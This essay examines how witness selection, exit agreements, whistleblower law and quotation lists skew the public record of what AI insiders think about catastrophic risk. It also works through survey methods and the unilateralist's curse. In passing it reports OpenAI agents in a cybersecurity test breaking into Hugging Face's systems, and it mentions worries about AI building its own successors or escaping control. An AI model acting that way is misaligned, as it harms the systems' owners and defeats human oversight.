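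In 2026 the choice of subjects and witnesses reinforced each other. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a March hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", where industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives. At the Banking Committee's hearing in June, participants mostly discussed economic or military dangers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, raised electricity prices, job losses and the debts of companies building data centres. One witness, Feith, was very worried about Nvidia's chips reaching China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). A tally of witnesses who "warned about AI" would include him alongside people who fear human extinction.

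The September hearing was about AI agents that attack computer systems. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, had announced the day before that he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and thought the leading companies might fully automate AI research within two years. Kokotajlo warned of companies leaving AI systems to build their own successors with less human supervision. These are informed opinions, but Hawley had chosen both the topic and witnesses who were likely to say something alarming about it.

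### Executives who declined

Hawley had also invited Altman, who did not come. The main example at the hearing involved Altman's company, OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. Senators heard this from an outside evaluator because nobody from OpenAI was on the panel.

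OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Altman may also have had legal reasons to stay away. Liu reports that, the day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in. Sworn answers from Altman could have helped the group's case. A general reluctance to discuss the dangers of AI is an unlikely explanation, because he had written about them only two weeks earlier.

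Huang declined Warren's invitation to the Banking Committee's hearing in June. He offered to host lawmakers at Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Warren complained that he would not repeat under oath his claim that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's chips to China. He later had a private dinner with Republican senators, as she pointed out in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. Her invitation concerned export controls and Nvidia's business in China, so his refusal is not evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

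Altman and Huang were both willing to talk to politicians in private. After the Hugging Face break-in, they were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Lawmakers may therefore know much more about executives' fears than the public does. But they may also hear a version that suits the company, with no rival expert there to challenge it the way Marcus challenged Altman in 2023.

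These two refusals are public because senators announced them. Congress does not publish a list of people who turn down invitations, and there appear to be no systematic data on how often AI executives do so. Suppose committees invited 20 executives, eight testified and 12 declined, but senators publicised only two of the refusals. Outsiders would put the refusal rate at two out of ten, or 20%, when it was 60%. Senators also have more reason to publicise a refusal by Altman or Huang than one by a little-known executive.

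Data on invitations would still leave out everyone the staff considered and rejected. Those rejections may matter more than refusals by people who were invited, since staff can interview prospective witnesses and drop anyone whose views don't suit the hearing. A researcher would need the early lists of candidates, which committees have little incentive to release.

### Evidence from volunteers

British parliamentary committees also invite witnesses, but they usually publish an open call for written evidence too. In 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did this for an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Anyone could respond. OpenAI's submission attracted attention mainly for the company's claim that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material.

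An open call for evidence largely removes the effect of selecting witnesses by invitation, but the evidence then depends more on who chooses to write. Publishers with a copyright grievance have a strong reason to respond, whereas an engineer who is mildly worried about extinction probably won't write a submission. British committees can accept evidence anonymously or in confidence, which could help employees who fear for their jobs. Confidential evidence may influence a committee's conclusions, but it doesn't add to the public record.

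The American system is less open to volunteers, though a committee can add outside letters to the official record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) includes letters from Stability AI and from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Google's parent company. Neither appeared on the panel. A worker without an executive title can therefore get into the record of a Senate hearing, but Stackhouse had to write to the committee himself, and the senators could not question him as they questioned Altman.

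## Confidentiality agreements and people who speak after leaving

An employee who volunteers evidence, as Stackhouse did, has to consider how the employer will react. Geoffrey Hinton wrote on Twitter that he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He denied leaving to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes a similar explanation he gave to MIT Technology Review.

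Hinton did not mention a contract or a threat. He seems to have held back out of consideration for his employer, although he was one of the most famous scientists in his field and could easily afford to leave. Junior colleagues have more to lose, so they probably hold back more.

Many Google DeepMind employees signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk that same month, but signing a statement that their chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also signed was much safer than giving a series of interviews.

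### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes theirs) once they have worked there for a set time. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

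Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, and said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, a former employee with millions at stake had good reason to stay quiet.

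On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clause. Outsiders could not easily tell who was still bound, because saying so would have broken the agreement.

A non-disparagement clause skews the record in the company's favour because it forbids only criticism. If 50 former employees thought a company was careless and 50 thought it was careful, and half of each group would normally speak, the public would hear 25 accounts of each kind. If everyone obeyed the clause, the public would hear 25 favourable accounts and no critical ones. When the clause is also secret, readers have no reason to suspect that critical accounts are missing.

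The clause covered criticism of OpenAI, so former employees could in principle have warned about AI in general. But it would be hard for them to explain their fears without commenting on how OpenAI was building the technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

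### Who signed "A Right to Warn"

Twelve days after OpenAI's message to former staff, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described risks that ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked AI companies to commit to four things:

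- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

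The signatories themselves illustrate how much easier it is to speak after leaving.

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to do so. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few to rule out chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if current staff feared retaliation, and some signatories said they did.

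Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, even though the company had just promised not to take away anyone's equity. They may have distrusted the promise or worried about what future employers would think.

### Why former staff are a skewed sample

People who leave an AI company may be more worried about risk than those who stay, since worry is a reason to leave. They are also freer to talk. Both differences make worried people more common among former employees who speak publicly than among staff as a whole.

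Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 senior staff are worried about AI. In one year, 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave, so 60 of the 130 leavers are worried. That is 46%, compared with 30% of the original staff. If half of the worried leavers speak publicly but only a tenth of the others do, the public hears from 30 worried people and seven others, so 81% of the former employees on record are worried.

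Ignoring former employees because they are unrepresentative would be just as misleading. In this example, 240 worried people still work at the company. If only 2% of them, about five people, speak publicly, the 30 who left provide most of the evidence that anyone inside is worried. The departures also reduce the share of remaining staff who are worried to 28%.

The most informative former employees would be people who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a partner's new job in another city. They would be as free to talk as anyone else who had left, but they would not have been selected for being worried. A researcher would have to seek them out, because they have little reason to publish a resignation letter.

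Some worried people stay because they think they can do more good inside, and some people leave for better pay. The gap between the two groups could therefore be smaller than in the example, or reversed.

### Why hundreds of current staff signed a letter in 2026

Current employees sometimes speak in large numbers. In February 2026, the US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Staff at those two companies published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

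An early count in The Decoder listed 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the total had passed 200 by 27 February, and Fortune (2026) put it at nearly 900 by 10 March. Only nine current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

One likely reason is that employees who signed were not opposing their own companies' leaders. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had already publicly supported Anthropic's position. A day after the first OpenAI employees signed, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The hundreds who signed later could have relied on his statement, unlike those first signatories.

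Complying with the letter would also require the companies to give up much less than complying with the superintelligence statement would. Google and OpenAI could refuse two military uses and still sell their models to almost everyone else. People could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill everyone, because surveillance and autonomous weapons are familiar political issues.

Once a few hundred people had signed the open letter, each new signatory took less of a risk, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of employees at once. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the number approached a thousand even after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Some employees of rival companies later signed a court filing in support of Anthropic, saying they did so in a personal capacity.

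Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. They all made signing easier, and a statement on extinction without them would probably attract fewer signatures even if staff cared about it just as much. The letter shows that Google and OpenAI staff were not under a blanket ban on public statements, but it can't be used to count people who fear losing control of AI, because it didn't cover that.

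### What whistleblower law protects

Legal protection could make employees less dependent on their employers' approval. Most state laws protect private-sector workers only when they report illegal conduct, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and companies can build dangerous AI without breaking the law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would too. Grassley said that too many people in AI "feel they're unable to speak up", according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

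The table compares the text of SB 53, from the California Legislature, with U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Who can report a danger | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What kind of danger | A specific and substantial danger from certain risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A substantial and specific danger that someone has failed to address properly |
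| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act |
| Statements to the press or public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

Under both, staff can also report violations of the law. In California, every employee has that right, including one who believes the company has misled the public about its safety rules.

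The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the California law. The law doesn't make clear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for one with over $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but they could probably work out who had used it, and nothing explicitly bars them from trying.

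The federal bill would close some of these gaps. It would also prevent employers from removing the new rights by contract, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, supports Grassley's bill but wants it to cover more people.

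Neither measure would do much to protect people who state opinions. A safety engineer in California has legal protection when telling the attorney general that a particular model has escaped its controls and might cause a disaster. SB 53 does not protect the same engineer for telling a newspaper that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, because the engineer has named no specific danger and has gone to the press. Researchers studying the industry's views mostly want to know general opinions like this one.

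Even protected reports would add little to the public record. California's legislators limited public access to them on the grounds that their contents might threaten public safety.

Employees may also fear retaliation even where the law forbids it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two events were unrelated and gave a different reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions.

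### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known resignation of 2026 was mostly a statement of opinion. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views a day later. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was worried about what competition would lead companies to do.

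Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so, as he pointed out, he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. This is good evidence that his warning, at least, was not publicity. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning that hurt only Anthropic might have made that stake more valuable, but his was about the whole industry.

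Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably waited for their stock to vest. If that is typical, the public hears staff's concerns long after they began.

Coxon's post was also a claim about what his colleagues believed, which makes it more useful than a statement of his own fears. A former employee can describe the opinions of people who won't speak for themselves. But Coxon knew only some of the people building AI, and those who discussed extinction with him were probably more worried than average.

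Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees backed him up. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks thought that extinction could happen within the next few years. Someone might write "could" in these posts whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

Hubinger and Marks used their own names and kept their jobs, so Anthropic's staff evidently did not have to resign to say such things. Anthropic already had a reputation for caution. If staff elsewhere are less free to speak, the public record will overrepresent opinions from Anthropic, and a reader could mistake one company's culture for the view of the industry.

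Leaving also brought Coxon invitations that a researcher with four months' tenure would not normally get. Dozens of members of Congress called for action after his post. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people familiar with talks between three senators said his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill. But one senior House Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

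### Asking staff without exposing them

Staff can hide their names from the public, as some signatories of a July 2026 letter did, but they still have to trust whoever collects the signatures. Survey researchers have two techniques that need less trust, because the person who reads an answer can't be sure what the respondent thinks.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. Suppose 500 staff get a list of four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have worked here for more than two years". Another 500 get the same four statements and a fifth, "I think AI could cause human extinction". Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones, so nobody has to say individually that they hold this view. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, apart from chance,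 so about 30% of the staff think AI could cause human extinction.

Someone who answers "five" reveals that they agree with all five statements, including the sensitive one, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

The list experiment is also imprecise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the 30% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about three points if they told the truth. With only 100 staff, the list experiment's margin grows to about 39 points, which makes it nearly useless for a small group such as a company's most senior scientists.

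Randomised response hides each answer behind a random event. Each person privately rolls a die before answering the question "Do you think AI could cause human extinction?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else tells the truth. If *p* is the true share who think so, the expected share of yes answers is

1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

If 367 out of 1,000 people say yes, *p* is about 30%. The margin of error is between four and five points, much smaller than for the list experiment.

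The protection is only partial, though. In this example, about 250 of the 367 people who said yes really think AI could cause extinction, so an employer who saw a yes could be 68% sure that the person holds that view. If the die determined more of the answers, people would be better protected but the estimate would be less precise. The method also relies on people following the instructions, and a nervous employee who rolls a one may say no anyway.

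Either technique could reduce the number of people who hide their opinions and might persuade a few more to take part, but neither can recover the views of people who don't respond. In the surveys described above, AI Impacts and the other researchers asked about risk directly. It is unclear whether anyone has tried either technique on the staff of an AI company.

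## Interviews, quoted risk estimates and who comes to lead an AI company

The best-known estimates of AI risk come from interviews in which a journalist asks a named person for a number, without the protection that a survey can give its respondents. People in the field call this number p(doom), the probability someone gives that AI will end in catastrophe. Campaigners, academics and journalists compile lists of these estimates. Millions of people first came across these estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

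### How people compile the lists

AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, last edited in March 2024, quotes nine people, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun. The compilers chose prominent developers because they understand the technology, may know what is happening inside the industry, and often make its decisions, but they give no rule for who counts as prominent. The collection includes quotations from Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) for five of the nine, so it partly reflects Ford's choice of interviewees and questions.

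AI Impacts warns of "strong selection bias" in who is quoted and in which of their words. The compilers tried to leave out quotations they knew were uncharacteristic, but that is hard when people change their minds. In Ford's 2018 book, Yoshua Bengio called scenarios of runaway superintelligence unrealistic. By May 2023 he was telling the Financial Times that people had to protect themselves against AI. Anyone who had found only the earlier quotation would have listed Bengio as a sceptic, although he became one of the most prominent people in the field to worry about AI risk.

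The collection also wrongly lists Altman and Amodei as signatories of the March 2023 pause letter. The compilers may have confused the letter with the statement on extinction, which both men signed.

Even an accurate quotation can mislead if it is too short. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). An editor who quoted only half of that answer could make him sound either calm or alarmed.

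Lists of risk estimates have different problems. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, names 22 people, only two of whom, Amodei and Elon Musk, run frontier AI companies. PauseAI cautions that people define doom differently and often give no date. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* gives a similar warning and marks the people who build or fund AI systems. Those marks help readers allow for conflicts of interest, but they don't help readers account for people missing from the list.

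### Where the best-known figures come from

In July 2023 the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He did not define "wrong" or give a date.

An estimate of 10% to 25% was later attributed to Amodei. eWeek says it came from an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. But Shapira posted the range on Twitter in October 2023 as Amodei's estimate, so he may only have been repeating something Amodei said elsewhere.

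In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These two figures leave no room for a mixed future, so he was probably giving a general impression. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance of AI going wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity", which is narrower than what Amodei had said. He may have become more worried since 2023, or he may just have been answering a different question.

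Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is more clearly defined. In February 2024 he told the Financial Times that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. That June, in a Q&A with the AI evaluator METR, he gave 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions, but said his own impression was more than 50%. Journalists usually repeat the lower figure. Hinton has since told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

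Musk told US senators in 2023 only that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero. At a summit in Saudi Arabia the following year, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). eWeek reports that in 2024 he gave a 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity. He may have said that on another occasion. If eWeek meant the Saudi remark, it gave only the top of his range and replaced the vague "goes bad" with the destruction of humanity.

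The oldest of these figures is a range of 5% to 50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He gave it in 2011 to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who interviewed experts by email between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces Kruel's message, which asked the experts for permission to publish their answers on a community blog. Kruel asked Legg how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the definition. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. At least one online list wrongly dates this answer to May 2025, when somebody looked up the interview.

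Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the newest estimate in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

| Person | Where the figure comes from | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Email interview, 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction, if AI is badly done | About a year after human-level AI |
| Hinton | Newspaper interview, 2024 | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
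| Musk | Summit, 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Amodei | Interview on stage, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Hubinger | Online post, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years |

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over 20 years is about 5% over 10 years, so Hubinger's estimate is roughly double Hinton's or more. A list that gives only the percentages, without the time periods, makes the two look equally worried.

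The definition of doom can matter even more. Someone might see a 5% chance of extinction, an 8% chance that humans survive but permanently lose control, and a 12% chance of some other disaster. That person's p(doom) is 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on what the interviewer counts as doom.

### Why the lists overrepresent some people

People who have given a striking number are convenient to quote again. On 9 September 2026, Axios published two articles that between them gave percentages from five people: Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Hubinger and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton, Musk and Amodei appeared in both, and only Hubinger's figure was new that week. One article gave Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and the other as 25%. The articles show how easily the same few estimates come to represent expert opinion, though two articles from one outlet can't show how journalists in general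 choose their sources.

Lists of risk estimates can easily leave out people who express concern without giving a number. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* reports that Altman answered "Yes" when asked in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity's existence. ControlAI, another campaign group, included this in its list of quotations, but PauseAI's list of numbers has no entry for Altman. Fortune's *Elon Musk says money won’t matter by 2036* (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, considers the odds of extinction to be above zero, which is hard to convert into a percentage.

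Garrison Lovely partly avoided this problem in Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. He started from a list of companies, so he could report finding no public statements on the subject from C.C. Wei, head of the chipmaker TSMC, or Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Someone who started by collecting memorable quotations would not notice that these two were missing.

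Old entries also stay on the lists. PauseAI still describes LeCun as working at Meta, Paul Christiano as working for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission. All three have since left those jobs, and their opinions may have changed too. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment became more robust, and that if they did lose control, "most people could die". He gave no new percentage, so a compiler would have nothing to replace his old one with.

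These effects could add up to a large bias. Suppose 20 of 100 executives put the risk at 20% and the other 80 put it at 2%. If half of the worried executives and one in 20 of the others state their estimates publicly, the public record has ten estimates of 20% and four of 2%. The median public estimate is then 20%, while the median for the whole group is 2%. If journalists quote each of these worried executives three times and each of the others once, 30 of the 34 published quotations are of the 20% figure.

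The bias could also run the other way. An executive who privately puts the risk at 50% may give a lower number, or none, to avoid sounding extreme or upsetting investors.

### What published timelines suggest about published risks

AI Impacts (2015) studied a similar bias in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who expects it soon has more reason to say so than someone who doesn't. The group imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will discuss it in their books. The median of the published predictions would therefore fall in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is 2050.

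Compilers can make the same mistake with predictions that people did publish. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. One dataset counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated, very roughly, that such biases make the median date in published predictions less than a decade too early. That effect is much smaller than the bias in its example of ten authors.

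AI Impacts argues that people who expect AI soon are more concerned about it and therefore talk about it more. Any tendency of worried people to talk more will distort lists of p(doom) estimates even more directly than forecasts of when AI will arrive, because the lists are supposed to measure concern itself.

The argument about missing predictions is weaker for risk, because someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still give a low number. Axios reported that LeCun, for example, has called it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But LeCun is a famous participant in the debate, and interviewers have little reason to ask for an estimate from an executive who never talks about extinction.

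AI Impacts also expects people with unusual opinions to publish them more often, whichever direction they lean. This could explain why the lists include both Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's dismissal. This pattern would make experts seem more divided than they are, without necessarily raising the average estimate.

A bias measured in years can't be converted into percentage points of risk. AI Impacts' method of comparing statements with surveys might work for risk, but only if both covered the same kind of people. Its 2023 survey of researchers found a median risk of 5%, well below the figures from Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Company leaders may be more worried than the average researcher, or the lists of quoted estimates may leave out calmer leaders. An anonymous survey of leaders could help separate these explanations.

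Predictions of dates are also easier to check than most estimates of risk. If someone predicts human-level AI by 2020, everyone can see in 2021 whether it has arrived. No event short of catastrophe would show that Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% was wrong, so compilers have no obvious moment to remove it.

### Companies whose leaders discuss extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compares how willing company leaders are to talk about catastrophe, without requiring them to estimate the risk as a number. The institute's staff collected evidence on seven companies from public sources and a company survey between March and June 2025. One of the 33 indicators was whether a company and its leaders discuss extreme risks. The table gives the findings as of July 2025.

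| Company | Official communications on extreme risks | Leaders' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Regular |
| OpenAI | Occasional | Occasional, with Altman more optimistic than before |
| Google DeepMind | Rare | Regular from DeepMind's leaders, none from Google's |
| xAI | None | Musk has raised concerns since 2014 |
| Meta | Rare | Rare, and mostly dismissive |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | Chief executive and chief scientist signed statements on catastrophic risks |
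| DeepSeek | None | None |

Meta and DeepSeek both look quiet in this table, but for different reasons. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called worries about extinction "complete B.S.", which is good evidence of what he believed. DeepSeek's chief executive rarely speaks in public about anything, and the Chinese government had reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so we can infer almost nothing about his opinions from his silence.

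The company soon became a little more open. The Future of Life Institute's November update, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), noted that the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli had told a state-backed conference he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society. His main example was job losses, so his remark is not evidence that he feared extinction.

The institute's categories are rough. It counts Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as evidence that Anthropic's leaders discuss extreme risks, though job loss is a different kind of danger. It also found that Google's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, although Pichai had told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that humanity might lose control of the technology. Obsolete reports that the interviewer's voice-over applied this remark to disinformation and fake images, and that it was unclear whether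 Pichai had meant it so narrowly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives companies credit for speaking about risk, so a company that wants a better grade has a reason to issue warnings. In the 2026 edition, companies could also earn credit for endorsing the institute's own statement on superintelligence. The institute concluded that public commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practices, because statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved.

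### Who decides to build

Even a complete list of AI leaders' opinions would be skewed by who becomes a leader, because some people do so by deciding that a dangerous technology is worth building. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a problem with such decisions the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each start a risky project without the others' agreement, and all estimate the danger with some error, the person who most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead.

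Suppose the true risk of a project is 10%, and five potential founders estimate it at 3%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 17%. The average of their estimates is correct. Each would build only if they thought the risk was below 5%, so only the one who estimated 3% starts a company. A journalist who interviews the founder will hear an estimate of 3%, less than a third of the true risk.

The problem gets worse as more people become able to act. If each person has a 20% chance of estimating the risk at below 5%, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 20 people, it is 99%. If the project needed support from three of the five, it would have only a 6% chance of going ahead.

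If this is how people come to lead AI companies, leaders should be less worried than researchers who could have started a company but chose not to. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not fit that prediction well. Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence came months before he co-founded OpenAI. Legg told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century" when DeepMind was about a year old. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues thought AI was so significant that they "really needed to get it right". He left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

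These founders had reason to compare the danger of building AI themselves with the danger of leaving it to others. Suppose the five estimates from 3% to 17% now describe the risk from AI that other companies will build anyway. Each person thinks a careful new company would cut this risk by a fifth, but would start one only if the cut were more than two percentage points. The people who estimated 13% and 17% expect cuts of 2.6 and 3.4 points, so they become founders. Their average estimate is 15%, compared with 10% for the whole group. With the same five estimates, then, the leaders can be much less worried or much more worried than their peers, depending on what they think would happen without them.

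Recruitment could strengthen this effect. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up human-level AI and its risks to see how people reacted, because he valued people who were comfortable with such ideas. If he preferred to work with people who took these ideas seriously, DeepMind's early staff would have thought more about AI risk than most researchers had.

The available figures suggest that leaders like Amodei are more worried than the typical researcher, as one would expect if they started building AI because they thought it was dangerous. But these figures come from the same skewed lists, and founders' accounts of their motives can also help attract staff and investors. Mark Zuckerberg, Pichai and Satya Nadella fit neither explanation, because their views on AI's dangers had little to do with their rise to the top of large technology companies.

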